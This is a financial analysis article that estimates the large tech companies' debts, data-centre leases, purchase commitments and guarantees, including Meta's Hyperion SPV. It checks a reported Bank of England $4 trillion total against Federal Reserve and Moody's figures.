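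Meta leaves some commitments out of its $454.52 billion total. It may have to pay up to $14.72 billion over five years for cloud capacity, but it will owe less if the provider sells that capacity to someone else. It also has clean-energy contracts lasting nine to 25 years that set no fixed volume, and it gives no total for them. Meta will therefore probably spend more than $454.52 billion under the contracts it has signed.

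### The latest figures for each company

The table shows the latest available figures for the six companies that Faisal lists as included in the Bank's estimate. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon report leases that have not yet started separately from purchase commitments, so the two columns do not overlap for those companies.

| Company | Leases not yet commenced | Purchase commitments, 30 September 2026 | What the purchase figure covers |
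|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $130.5 billion (30 September 2026) | $924.4 billion | Includes open orders; $802.1 billion without commitments of a year or less |
| Amazon | $164.9 billion (30 September 2026) | $254.4 billion | $159.6 billion for property and equipment; $94.8 billion for energy, digital content and software |
| Meta | $355.7 billion (30 September 2026) | $454.5 billion | Non-cancellable contracts only |
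| Microsoft | $329.1 billion (30 June 2026) | – | No total in its September filing |
| Oracle | $260 billion (probably 31 May 2026) | – | – |
| SpaceX | – | – | – |

The Oracle figure comes from 中财网's *AI数据中心热潮下巨头背负1万亿租赁重压* (2026), which reported it in early August. Oracle's leases run for 15 to 19 years.

Microsoft and Oracle have both filed newer accounts. Sean puts the five companies' uncommenced leases at about $1,304 billion in their latest filings. Subtracting the leases of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta leaves about $653 billion for Microsoft and Oracle, $64 billion more than the table shows. Most of the increase is probably Microsoft's, but the split between the two companies cannot be calculated from the total.

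The missing purchase commitments are a bigger problem for anyone rebuilding the Bank's total. The next places to look are Microsoft's annual reports, which have traditionally included a table of contractual obligations with a line for purchases, and the notes in Oracle's, which have listed unconditional purchase obligations. Published counts of the largest hyperscalers' commitments usually omit SpaceX. In SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the September quarter, the notes to the accounts begin on page 10 and management's discussion on page 38.

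Alphabet has the smallest lease figure of the five, but its purchase figure is about twice Meta's. Part of the gap comes from differences in what each company counts, though even Alphabet's narrower total of $802.1 billion is far above Meta's. Alphabet has signed long-term agreements that reserve suppliers' production capacity up to 2032, and it expects to make the large majority of those payments by the end of 2031. It seems to have committed mainly to equipment and energy, while Microsoft and Oracle have committed to very large sums in rent.

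### How fast the commitments have grown

Uncommenced leases at three of the companies more than tripled within a year.

| Company | Earlier figure | Later figure | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $42.6 billion (September 2025) | $130.5 billion (September 2026) | 3.1 |
| Microsoft | $92.7 billion (June 2025) | $329.1 billion (June 2026) | 3.6 |
| Meta | $103.8 billion (December 2025) | $355.7 billion (September 2026) | 3.4 |

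Moody's Ratings (2026) counted $231 billion for the five companies together at the end of 2024 and $662 billion a year later. Sean's figure of $1,304 billion is almost double the $662 billion.

Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (March 2026) reported that Microsoft and Meta had each added nearly $50 billion of leases in a quarter, which helped to bring the largest cloud companies' total above $700 billion. Meta then added $79 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $96 billion in the second and $77 billion in the third.

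Much of the third-quarter increase was visible in advance. Meta disclosed in accounts filed on 30 July that it had signed about $68 billion of further data-centre leases that month, according to Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet*. Companies report important events that happen between the end of a quarter and the filing date, and a count based only on quarter-end figures misses them.

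These increases are also net of leases that have begun. If Meta signs $90 billion of leases in a quarter and takes over buildings with $13 billion of rent to pay, its figure rises by $77 billion. Delays keep the figure higher, because a lease stays in the note until the building is ready. A rising total can reflect slow construction and late power connections as well as new contracts, and the quarterly figures do not separate delays from new contracts.

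Purchase commitments have grown at least as quickly. Meta's rose from $237.67 billion in March to $349.31 billion in June and $454.52 billion in September, a 91% increase in six months. Moody's found that purchase commitments at the five companies had roughly tripled to $1.57 trillion, according to All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026). The commitments are growing so fast that two careful estimates made a quarter apart could easily differ by several hundred billion dollars.

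### What the rent is worth today

Suppose a lease commences today and the tenant pays $1 billion at the end of each year for 15 years. The nominal value is $15 billion. To find the present value at an interest rate of 6%, divide the first payment by 1.06, the second by 1.06 squared, and so on. The first payment is worth about $943 million today and the fifteenth only $417 million. There is a shortcut for adding them up:

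Present value = $1 billion × (1 − 1.06⁻¹⁵) ÷ 0.06 = about $9.7 billion

If the lease starts two years from now, every payment comes two years later. Dividing $9.7 billion by 1.06 squared gives about $8.6 billion, or 58% of the nominal value.

A company that borrowed $9.7 billion at 6% and repaid it in 15 equal yearly instalments would pay $1 billion a year, the same as the tenant's rent. Its balance sheet would show $9.7 billion of debt on the first day. Counting the lease as $15 billion when adding it to other companies' debt makes the tenant look more indebted than the borrower, although their payments are identical.

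A total that readers will compare with debt should include leases at their present value. Nominal values are useful for working out how much cash a company has promised to pay, but that total should also include future interest on bonds. The most misleading choice is to add nominal rent to the face value of bonds, which may be what the Bank did.

A total that mixes the two measures also falls when a lease moves from the note to the balance sheet. On the day the building opens, $15 billion disappears from the note and $9.7 billion appears on the balance sheet, so the total drops by $5.3 billion even though the tenant owes the same rent. As more data centres open, these drops will hold down the total's growth.

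Applying the 58% to all $1,304 billion of uncommenced leases gives a present value of about $750 billion. This is a rough estimate because it assumes that every lease runs for 15 years, has level rent and starts in two years. Some of Meta's leases run for 30 years, and the present value of a 30-year lease starting in two years would be about 41% of its nominal value. Discounting reduces the value of short leases that start soon by much less. Still, it could plausibly remove $500 billion or more from the lease part of a $4 trillion total.

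Discounting also changes some comparisons in the press. 中财网 reported in August that the five companies' commitments of $1.09 trillion for leases that had not yet started were nearly four times their recorded lease liabilities of $285 billion. The commitments are in nominal terms, while the liabilities are recorded at present value. Discounted to 58% of its nominal value, the $1.09 trillion becomes about $630 billion, or 2.2 times the recorded liabilities.

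The recorded liability also depends on the interest rate used. When a tenant cannot determine the lease's own rate, US rules require it to use the rate it would pay on a similar secured loan. Financially weaker companies pay higher rates, so they record smaller liabilities for the same rent. At 8.5%, close to the recent yield on Oracle's 2031 bonds, the 15-year lease has a present value of $8.3 billion instead of $9.7 billion. (Oracle's secured rate would probably be lower than its bond yield.) Comparisons between hyperscalers should therefore use the same rate for all of them.

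Discounting affects purchase commitments less because many fall due soon, though long power contracts are an exception. Amazon expects to pay nearly half of its $159.6 billion in commitments for property and equipment by the end of 2027, and Meta expects to pay about 37% of its commitments by then. At a 6% discount rate, a payment due in two years loses 11% of its value.

### Mistakes in adding up the notes

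The easiest error is to count a lease twice after it has started. The $969 billion that Moody's reported for the end of 2025 included $307 billion of payments on leases that had already started. Adding the full $969 billion to balance-sheet liabilities would count those leases once at nominal value and again at present value. Only the $662 billion for leases that had not yet started should be added.

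Mixing dates also causes double counting. If someone adds uncommenced leases from Microsoft's June accounts to lease liabilities from its September accounts, any building that opened in between appears in both. All the figures for one company should come from the same filing.

Press totals need similar care. In *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, Rijo (2026) puts Alphabet's commitments at $1.08 trillion, but its purchase commitments and uncommenced leases add up to about $1.055 trillion. The $25 billion difference may be rent on leases that have begun, in which case adding the $1.08 trillion to the liabilities on Alphabet's balance sheet would count that rent twice. Alphabet's narrower purchase figure also includes $4.5 billion of standby letters of credit, under which a bank pays a supplier if Alphabet does not. A separate list of guarantees could easily include these again.

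Some purchase commitments are unrelated to AI. Alphabet's note for December 2025, also headed *Commitments and Contingencies*, included $7.7 billion for content licences. Meta's total includes Reality Labs hardware, and Amazon combines digital content and software with energy in its $94.8 billion line. Amazon also buys equipment for its warehouses. The accounts seldom give enough detail to remove these items, although Alphabet's licences are tiny compared with $802.1 billion.

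Whether to exclude ordinary supply contracts depends on what the total is meant to measure. The Bank seems to be aiming to measure everything the hyperscalers owe, in which case these contracts belong in the total, as does debt from before the AI boom. But it would then be wrong to call all $4 trillion "AI commitments", and the label would be most misleading for Amazon because of its large retail business.

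Including extension options can inflate the lease figures. Suppose a company signs a five-year lease at $1 billion a year, with two five-year extension options. It has promised to pay $5 billion, and would owe another $10 billion only if it used both options.

Under US rules, a tenant leaves out option years unless it is reasonably certain to extend the lease, for example because moving its equipment would cost too much. That is a judgement, so two companies with identical leases could report $5 billion and $15 billion. An outsider should use the reported figure without adding more option years.

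A short lease exposes the landlord and its lenders to the risk that the tenant will leave after five years. Some hyperscalers take on part of that risk by guaranteeing the building's value if they leave. The guarantee is a separate obligation from the rent, and can be binding even if the hyperscaler has not committed to paying rent in later years.

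## Guarantees, backstops and special purpose vehicles

A hyperscaler that guarantees a data centre's value is often helping a special purpose vehicle (SPV) to borrow. The SPV's lenders generally can't make the hyperscaler repay the loan, so they rely on its rent and guarantees. Guarantees are the hardest part of the Bank of England's $4 trillion estimate to value, because their cost depends on whether other companies fail and how much used buildings and chips will sell for.

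### How an SPV pays for a data centre

Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion. An investment fund and a hyperscaler set up an SPV and put in $1 billion of their own money as equity. The fund pays $800 million and the hyperscaler $200 million. The SPV borrows the other $9 billion by selling debt privately to a few large investors, such as private credit funds and insurers.

The hyperscaler agrees to rent the whole site for 15 years at $1 billion a year. At an interest rate of 6%, the SPV needs about $927 million a year to repay its $9 billion loan over those 15 years, so the rent covers the payments. The SPV has no other income, and few investors would lend it that much without the lease. With the lease, their main risk is that the hyperscaler stops paying. The SPV's debt can therefore have investment-grade features when the hyperscaler has an investment-grade rating, as the BIS notes.

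The loan appears on the SPV's balance sheet, and the hyperscaler pays rent over many years instead of a large sum upfront. The BIS calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing" because the obligations are "economically akin to debt".

A 15-year lease stays off the hyperscaler's balance sheet only until the building opens, when the hyperscaler records a lease liability of about $9.7 billion, more than the SPV's loan. A four-year lease at the same rent would add only about $3.5 billion, but the hyperscaler could leave when it ended, while the SPV still owed $7.3 billion. A guarantee of the building's value reassures the lenders and adds nothing to the hyperscaler's recorded liabilities as long as a payment is unlikely.

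### The test of control

A company must consolidate any business it controls, which means including all of that business's assets and debts in its own accounts. Whoever holds a majority of the votes usually has control. US accounting rules use a different test for a "variable interest entity", a company in which votes are a poor guide to control, for example because the owners have put in very little equity.

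A company must consolidate such an entity if it is the entity's "primary beneficiary". Longport's *"Implicit Guarantee" but "Not Consolidated"!*, an article on an investment site, gives the two conditions. The company must have the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance. It must also have an obligation to absorb significant losses or a right to receive significant benefits.

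Both conditions must hold, so a hyperscaler that would bear most of an SPV's losses can leave it off its balance sheet if someone else makes the most important decisions. Owning only 20% of the SPV does not by itself determine whether the hyperscaler must include it.

### Meta's Hyperion deal

In October 2025 Meta (2025) announced that it would develop Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, through a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. Bisnow's *Meta Pushes Its Largest Data Center Project Off Its Books* described the deal as a turning point in Big Tech's use of SPVs. Nine months later Meta (2026) announced a very similar venture in El Paso, Texas, with the investment firm BlackRock.

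| | Hyperion, Louisiana | El Paso, Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 2025 | July 2026 |
| Ownership | Blue Owl funds 80%, Meta 20% | BlackRock funds 80%, Meta 20% |
| Development costs | About $27 billion | About $14 billion |
| Partner's cash contribution | About $7 billion | About $4.9 billion |
| Cash paid out to Meta | About $3 billion | About $1 billion |
| Debt | $27.3 billion | $12.5 billion |
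| Lease | Four years, renewable up to 20 | Four years, renewable up to 20 |
| Highest guaranteed value | About $28 billion | About $13 billion |

Hyperion's $27 billion covers the buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. It does not cover the servers, which become obsolete much sooner.

Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings to the venture. Its announcement gave no value for them, but the other figures imply about $4.75 billion. After the $3 billion payout, Meta would have had about $1.75 billion in the venture (20%) and Blue Owl $7 billion (80%). Meta valued its stake at $1.83 billion at the end of 2025, close to that estimate.

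Beignet Investor, which holds part of Blue Owl's stake, issued the bonds, according to Longport's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!*, which relays reporting by The Information. Fortune (2025) instead calls the joint venture itself Beignet. Meta's announcement supports The Information's version, because it describes the debt as part of the capital Blue Owl raised.

The $27.3 billion of bonds is more than Blue Owl's $21.6 billion (80%) share of the development costs. Some of the difference probably covers interest during construction, since Meta's leases do not start until 2029. In El Paso, the debt also exceeds BlackRock's $11.2 billion share of the costs, so both partners seem to have put in little of their own money. invest24, an anonymous page that collects press reports, puts Hyperion's equity at about $2.5 billion, or roughly 8% of the money raised. If that is right,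 most of Blue Owl's $7 billion contribution came from the bonds.

Morgan Stanley arranged the sale. Meta named one buyer, the bond investor PIMCO, and Fortune reported that BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds. According to invest24, they had an A+ rating, slightly below Meta's AA-, and paid 2.25 percentage points more than US government bonds.

Meta disclosed in its March 2026 accounts that the first four-year term commits it to about $12.31 billion of rent, or roughly $3.1 billion a year. The four-year total is less than half of what Beignet Investor borrowed. If Meta renewed four times at the same rent, it would pay about $62 billion over 20 years, but only the first term's rent counts as a lease commitment.

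The leases start on 1 June 2029, according to *Study*, a newsletter article by findvalue23 that draws on an S&P report. If construction runs late, Meta still has to pay the full rent, which it recovers gradually through credits. Meta also covers any costs above 105% of the budget, a threshold of about $28.4 billion if the budget is the full $27 billion. These terms shift much of the risk of delays and cost overruns from the lenders to Meta, which owns only a fifth of the venture.

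Meta can decline to renew at the end of each term, for the first time in 2033. If it leaves and certain other conditions apply, it must pay any shortfall between the property's market value and an agreed threshold. The thresholds start at about $28 billion in total and fall over time. The guarantee lasts for the first 16 years of operations, which appears to cover all four dates when Meta could decline to renew.

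At both sites the guarantee is initially slightly larger than the debt. As long as the guaranteed value falls no faster than the debt, the lenders should get their money back even if Meta leaves and the campus is worth very little. This protection made "all the difference" in starting a bidding war among lenders, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025).

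Meta put its maximum exposure to loss from the venture at $45.99 billion on 31 March 2026. This consists of $2.37 billion for its stake, $12.31 billion of rent, about $28 billion for the guarantee and about $3.3 billion that Meta still expects to put in. The total is far above the $27 billion cost of the campus because it combines the first term's rent with the guarantee at its highest level.

### Why Meta leaves Hyperion off its balance sheet

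Meta treats the venture as a variable interest entity but does not consider itself the primary beneficiary. It decided that the venture's performance depends most on remarketing the campus, which includes negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties. Meta bases its accounting treatment on not having the power to make those decisions, and does not argue that its possible losses are small.

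Remarketing matters only if Meta leaves, and Meta decides whether to renew its lease. It has leased the whole campus and manages both the construction and the property. Although Blue Owl controls the venture's board, Longport argued that Meta's position on not consolidating the venture contradicts its actual capabilities. Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young, also flagged the decision not to consolidate.

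Meta can reasonably defend leaving the venture out of its accounts. Its rent covers the early years, so the owners' largest uncertainty is what the campus will earn or sell for afterwards. An auditor can also flag a difficult judgement without rejecting it, and Meta's March 2026 accounts still left the venture out. The treatment may well follow the rules, but readers can learn little from it about how much of the risk Meta carries. If Meta had borrowed the $27.3 billion itself, its long-term debt that March would have been about $86 billion instead of $58.75 billion.

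### What a residual value guarantee can cost

A residual value guarantee is a promise to pay the shortfall if an asset is worth less than an agreed sum on a set date. For example, a company might guarantee that a site will be worth $6 billion when its lease ends.

| What happens | Payment under the guarantee |
|---|---|
| The company renews the lease | Nothing |
| It leaves, and the site is worth $7 billion | Nothing |
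| It leaves, and the site is worth $4 billion | $2 billion |
| It leaves, and the site is worth $1 billion | $5 billion |

A total of the company's commitments may include the full $6 billion, whichever of these is most likely. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr, quoted by Lichtenberg, described the Fed's $3 trillion as the "potential maximum nominal value" of the obligations it counted. The Fed therefore seems to have counted guarantees at their maximum, and the Bank may have done the same.

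The expected cost is much smaller than the maximum. If there is a 10% chance that the company leaves a site worth $4 billion, and it otherwise pays nothing, the expected cost is $200 million. The company would pay the maximum only if the site were worthless, which is unlikely for land and buildings with a large power connection.

However, average data-centre prices are a poor guide to what a guarantee will cost. A hyperscaler is most likely to leave a site when it needs less computing than it expected, and other companies may need less at the same time. Its guarantees at several sites could then fall due together, when few buyers want data centres.

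Suppose that by 2033 the guaranteed value of Hyperion has fallen to $25 billion and the campus is worth $15 billion. If Meta left then, it would owe the $10 billion difference, having already paid $12.31 billion in rent. Staying for the remaining 16 years would cost about $49 billion at the same rent. If Meta had no use for the campus, it would probably save money by leaving, so the guarantee does not tie it to the site for 20 years.

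Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it does not consider a payment probable. "Probable" means likely, so a company could have a 30% chance of owing $10 billion and still record nothing. Meta also counts only four years of rent, which implies it is not reasonably certain to renew. For both judgements to be right, Meta must be fairly likely to stay, or the campus must be likely to hold its value if Meta leaves. Either is possible, but outsiders cannot check the probabilities Meta used.

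### Backstops for other companies' leases

A hyperscaler can also support a data centre that another company rents. Suppose a developer wants to build one for a young cloud company that will pay $400 million a year in rent for ten years. Lenders doubt that the tenant will last that long. If a hyperscaler promises to pay the rent or take over the lease if the tenant fails, the developer can borrow much more cheaply.

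The backstop covers up to $4 billion of rent. If the tenant fails after four years, $2.4 billion of that rent remains. The hyperscaler might use the building itself, or rent it to another tenant for $300 million a year and lose $600 million in total.

In August 2025, Google gave a backstop of this kind to the cloud company Fluidstack, which was leasing space from TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that had moved into data centres. Google promised to cover up to about $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations and in return received the right to buy shares in TeraWulf. According to Lichtenberg, the Fed found that such arrangements let companies with strong credit support weaker projects "without having an immediate, direct effect on the balance sheets" of the stronger companies.

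Other backstops cover computing capacity instead of rent. In September 2025 the chip maker Nvidia agreed to a $6.3 billion deal that requires it, until early 2032, to buy any data-centre capacity that CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, cannot sell to others. Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* describes this as Nvidia underwriting the residual value of its own hardware. Nvidia did not guarantee a resale price, but its promise to buy capacity makes the chips safer collateral because they will earn money even if other customers disappear. Meta's obligation to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity is similar, since it shrinks if the provider finds other customers.

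### Loans against chips

Specialist computing companies have borrowed about $35 billion against their AI chips and other assets, according to Chicago Booth. If a borrower stops paying, the lender can take the chips and sell them. But a faster generation of chips arrives every two or three years, and nobody yet knows what used chips will be worth. A lender with a ten-year loan against a building has a much better idea of what it could recover.

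According to 樊, the Fed found that chip makers often deal with this problem by guaranteeing the chips' resale value. The guarantee helps a customer borrow to buy more chips, so the chip maker gains a sale but takes on a possible future loss. Chip makers and hyperscalers also often buy shares in these customers, which adds to the circular financing that worries the Bank of England. The Fed concluded that these companies could lose far more in a downturn than the liabilities shown on their balance sheets.

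In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone created an SPV to raise $35 billion of debt. The SPV buys chips and leases them to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, and Anthropic's payments service the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the SPV can sell the chips, and Broadcom, which makes them, has guaranteed to cover a shortfall.

The SPV repays its senior notes before its junior notes. Chicago Booth treats the senior notes as a claim on Broadcom's promise and the junior notes as a claim on the chips. Suppose the SPV still owes $20 billion on the senior notes and $5 billion on the junior notes when Anthropic stops paying, and the chips sell for $12 billion. If the promise covers only the senior notes, Broadcom pays their holders the remaining $8 billion and the junior investors get nothing. The senior notes could therefore pay an interest rate close to Broadcom's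 own.

The guarantee has a serious weakness, because Broadcom's business depends on selling AI chips. If several AI companies failed together, used chips would flood the market and Broadcom would sell fewer new ones, so it would owe the most when it was least able to pay. Insurers that guaranteed complex debt before the 2008 financial crisis had the same problem. A hyperscaler with a large advertising or retail business is a safer guarantor, although a fall in demand for AI would still hurt it.

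### Promises outside the Bank's group

Some of the largest promises probably fall outside the $4 trillion. The table assumes that the Bank counted the six companies that Faisal named.

| Promise | Who made it | Most it could cost | In the six-company group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of Hyperion | Meta | About $28 billion | Yes |
| Value of the El Paso campus | Meta | About $13 billion | Yes |
| Unsold cloud capacity | Meta | $14.72 billion | Yes |
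| Fluidstack's leases | Google (Alphabet) | About $3.2 billion | Yes |
| CoreWeave's unsold capacity | Nvidia | $6.3 billion | No |
| Debt on Anthropic's chips | Broadcom | Not disclosed; total debt is $35 billion | No |

The Bank may not have counted every promise made by companies in the group, because its staff may have missed some or judged them too uncertain. Nvidia and Broadcom are in the Fed's group of seven, so the Fed's total may include their promises.

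The Bank's total probably also excludes the debts of CoreWeave, Anthropic and the SPVs. For Hyperion, the total would include Meta's rent and perhaps its guarantee, but not Beignet Investor's $27.3 billion of bonds. If a chip maker's guarantee fails, the loss would fall on lenders whose loans are not in the $4 trillion.

### Sharing risk and obscuring it

These structures have advantages. A data-centre building can last for decades, and an SPV can pay for it with long-term debt, so nobody has to refinance the whole project every few years. Hyperion's owners and lenders share risks that Meta would otherwise carry alone. Meta can leave, and its partners and lenders earn a return for accepting the remaining uncertainty.

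Guarantees from suppliers can also make sense. A chip maker knows better than a bank how quickly its products will become obsolete, and may be able to find new buyers for used ones. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) attributes circular investment partly to such differences in information and partly to companies' need to secure scarce inputs. It found that 46% of the value of AI companies' investments in one another between 2021 and 2025 was between companies that also had a supply relationship. These made up only 16% of the number of deals, so they were larger on average than the rest.

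But Frost and colleagues also warn that circular investment makes the sector more opaque. The same computing contract can represent future sales for the supplier, evidence of income for its lender and a purchase commitment for the customer. An investor who holds securities in all three companies may appear diversified while depending on one customer to pay.

Hyperion shows how hard it can be to tell who would bear a loss. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth slightly less than the guaranteed value, Meta pays the difference. If Meta stays but later rents are low, the venture's owners may earn less than they hoped. If Meta is in financial trouble, the bondholders could lose money despite the guarantee. The guarantee ends after 16 years, and the outcome then depends on how much debt remains. PIMCO and BlackRock can study the contracts before deciding what to pay for the bonds, but investors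 in their funds usually see much less information. Barr warned that this opacity can make market sell-offs worse "as it is hard to know where risk resides".

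## Adding up the parts and checking the total against other estimates

Published figures for five hyperscalers add up to between about $3.9 trillion and $4.35 trillion, so the Bank of England's estimate of just over $4 trillion is plausible. The range is wide because the figures have different dates and the companies define their commitments differently. Both the Bank's total and this one are gross and count some payments more than once.

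### How much the hyperscalers had borrowed

The Federal Reserve's $800 billion debt figure is too high for this sum because it includes Broadcom and Nvidia. EconoTimes reported that the seven companies had passed that amount by mid-2026, while Fed Governor Michael Barr expected them to pass it by year-end.

Barr's version is almost certainly right if "debt" means borrowing. In a July count for the software company Finterm, *No, Big Tech Isn't Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt*, Leung (2026) found $430 billion of bonds, loans and similar borrowing in the filings of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Most of those filings probably ran to the end of March. The seven companies could have passed $800 billion by the end of June only if Broadcom's and Nvidia's debt, plus a few months of new borrowing by the other five, came to more than $370 billion. The Bank expects hyperscalers to sell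 only about $305 billion of bonds in all of 2026.

EconoTimes could be right if the Fed also counted leases that have begun. 中财网 put the five companies' recorded lease liabilities at $285 billion in August. Adding these to the $430 billion would give $715 billion, only $85 billion short of $800 billion. But if the $800 billion included leases that had already begun, Barr would have had little reason to describe it as still to come.

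By November the five companies owed more than $430 billion. Adding the Bank's whole forecast for 2026 gives $735 billion, which is probably too high because it counts bonds from the first months of the year twice and leaves out repayments. Their debt most likely lies between the two figures.

### Rebuilding the total

Microsoft's and Oracle's purchase commitments are the largest missing item, but other totals allow a rough estimate. Moody's counted $1.57 trillion of purchase commitments at the five companies. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article that rebuilds the Fed's total from company filings, gives $707 billion for Alphabet around the end of June. Subtracting Alphabet's figure, Meta's $349 billion for June and Amazon's $254 billion for September from Moody's total leaves about $260 billion for Microsoft and Oracle together.

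This could easily be wrong by tens of billions, because Moody's may define purchase commitments differently and Amazon's June figure was probably lower. But it is believable, since Leung found $142.1 billion of purchase and construction commitments for Microsoft alone in June 2025, and commitments across the industry have grown quickly since.

The table adds up the five companies' obligations in billions of dollars.

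| Part | Lower count | Higher count | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 430 | 735 | New bonds in 2026 |
| Leases that have begun | 285 | 285 | – |
| Leases not yet commenced | 1,304 | 1,304 | – |
| Purchase commitments | 1,770 | 1,890 | Alphabet's open orders |
| Guarantees and backstops | 83 | 137 | Two counts of the same companies |
| Total | About 3,870 | About 4,350 | |

The lower figure for guarantees comes from Cape Fear Advisors, which found $51.4 billion at Alphabet, $28 billion at Meta and $3.3 billion at Oracle. Credit backstops for data-centre projects make up $43.8 billion of Alphabet's total. The $3.2 billion that Google promised for Fluidstack's leases in 2025 was a small early example of these. The higher figure comes from Moody's. Meta's guarantee in El Paso and its promise to buy unsold cloud capacity would explain about half of the $54 billion difference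 between the two estimates.

The Bank's figure falls in the lower half of the range. Debt has the widest gap in the table because the published count is older than the other figures, even though companies report debt more clearly than anything else. Using the five companies' latest filings would close most of that gap. Purchase commitments would remain uncertain because the companies differ on what to include.

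A matching total does not prove that the Bank used this method, because a different sum can give the same answer. Leung found that the five companies' total liabilities, which include unpaid bills and taxes, came to $1.35 trillion. Adding the $2.8 trillion of off-balance-sheet obligations that Moody's counted gives $4.15 trillion, which also fits "just over $4 trillion". The Bank almost certainly did not add these two figures, because the press accounts list debt and not all liabilities.

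### What could explain a gap

The date of the accounts probably matters most. Between the June and September figures, uncommenced leases rose by at least $164 billion. Alphabet's uncommenced leases grew by 53.2% in that quarter, according to Sean. Meta's purchase commitments rose by $105 billion, and Alphabet's rose by about $95 billion if Cape Fear Advisors used Alphabet's narrower definition. These lease and purchase-commitment increases total about $365 billion.

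Without them, the range would be roughly $3.5 trillion to $4 trillion. A total based on June accounts would therefore be unlikely to exceed $4 trillion unless the Bank included items missing from the table. This weakly suggests that the Bank's staff used some September accounts.

The table has no figures for SpaceX, which Faisal includes among the Bank's hyperscalers. SpaceX's $32 billion debt deal would add less than 1% to the total, but its leases and purchase commitments could add much more.

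The total could change by $285 billion depending on whether it includes leases that have begun. EconoTimes lists "leases" among the items the Bank counted but doesn't specify whether these include leases already on the balance sheet. If the Bank left those out, its figure is near the top of the comparable range, which is about $3.6 trillion to $4.1 trillion. The table also omits leases on buildings that opened over the summer, because the September note no longer included their rent and the $285 billion dates from before they opened.

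Recent guarantees are easy to miss too. On 17 August Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion at a data-centre campus in Ohio that SB Energy is developing, with OpenAI as a tenant. Nvidia pays if a tenant becomes insolvent or fails to make up missed payments, and the limit declines over 20 years. Cape Fear Advisors had found $115 billion of guarantees across the Fed's seven companies around the end of June, so this one contract nearly doubled the amount. Nvidia isn't in the group of companies the Bank probably counted, but a similar guarantee by a hyperscaler would add about 2.5% to the Bank's total.

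Discounting would make a larger difference than any of these. The rough present value from the section on leases would reduce the figure for uncommenced leases by about $550 billion and lower the range to between $3.3 trillion and $3.8 trillion. The Bank's $4 trillion figure fits undiscounted rent better, although the Bank could have discounted rent and still reached that figure by including more companies or contracts.

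### The Federal Reserve's and Moody's totals

The Fed and Moody's both leave debt out of their totals, so neither figure is a direct rival to the Bank's.

| | Bank of England | Federal Reserve | Moody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2026 | November 2026 | September 2026 |
| Total | Just over $4 trillion | Over $3 trillion | About $2.8 trillion |
| Companies | Probably Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX | Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle |
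| Items | Debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backstops | Leases not yet commenced, take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees | Leases not yet commenced, purchase commitments and guarantees |
| Date of accounts | Unknown | Second quarter of 2026 | Probably mid-2026 |
| Method | Internal estimate; treatment of future payments unknown | Maximum amounts, undiscounted | Sums from company accounts, probably undiscounted |

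The Fed's total consists of over $1 trillion of leases and over $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and guarantees, according to Lichtenberg. Cape Fear Advisors tried to reproduce it from the seven companies' filings and found $1.14 trillion of leases, $1.93 trillion of purchase and supply contracts and $115 billion of guarantees, or $3.18 trillion in all. It read the Fed's chart as showing about $3.07 trillion.

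Most of the $110 billion difference is in the leases, which appear to be about $1 trillion on the Fed's chart. The date of Microsoft's accounts might explain this. Microsoft's uncommenced leases rose from $196.6 billion in March to $329.1 billion in June. Using the March figure would lower Cape Fear Advisors' $1.14 trillion to about $1.01 trillion, which is close to the Fed's figure, though the match could be a coincidence.

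All-Weather Media reported that the Moody's total of $2.8 trillion consists of more than $1 trillion of leases, $1.57 trillion of purchase commitments and $137 billion of guarantees. Subtracting the purchase commitments and guarantees from the total leaves about $1.09 trillion for leases, the same figure 中财网 gave in August.

The Fed's and Moody's totals are closer than they look. Nvidia has $279 billion of supply and capacity contracts and $3.5 billion of guarantees, and Broadcom has $29 billion of guarantees. Removing these from Cape Fear Advisors' version of the Fed's total leaves about $2.87 trillion, which is about $70 billion more than Moody's total. The $2.87 trillion still includes Broadcom's purchase contracts.

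This agreement suggests the arithmetic is sound, but the estimates are not independent, because they all depend on the same few companies' filings. If a company leaves out a contract because it has no fixed volume, every total built from filings will probably exclude it.

An earlier estimate quickly went out of date. In July, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei put five companies' off-balance-sheet liabilities at $1.65 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *AI investment pushes hidden liabilities at US tech giants*. Leung reproduced that total by adding $821.4 billion of leases that had not yet started to $829.2 billion of purchase and construction commitments. Alphabet's next quarterly filing then raised the total to $2.14 trillion.

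Much of the gap between Nikkei's $1.65 trillion and the $2.8 trillion from Moody's came from newer accounts and a longer list of items, so the two figures don't show that commitments grew by 70% in two months. Nikkei's figure seems to have used Microsoft's purchase commitments from June 2025, and it had no separate category for guarantees.

### Why commitments are not comparable with debt

The Fed warned that its off-balance-sheet figures are "not directly comparable" with debt. One reason is that they are undiscounted. Another is that a borrower has already received the money, while a company with a purchase commitment has not yet received the goods.

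Suppose one company owes $10 billion on bonds and another has ordered $10 billion of chips for next year. If the chip maker never delivers, the second company does not have to pay. If the second company goes bankrupt before delivery, the chip maker can sell the chips elsewhere and claim mainly for its losses. If the first company goes bankrupt, its bondholders can claim the full $10 billion.

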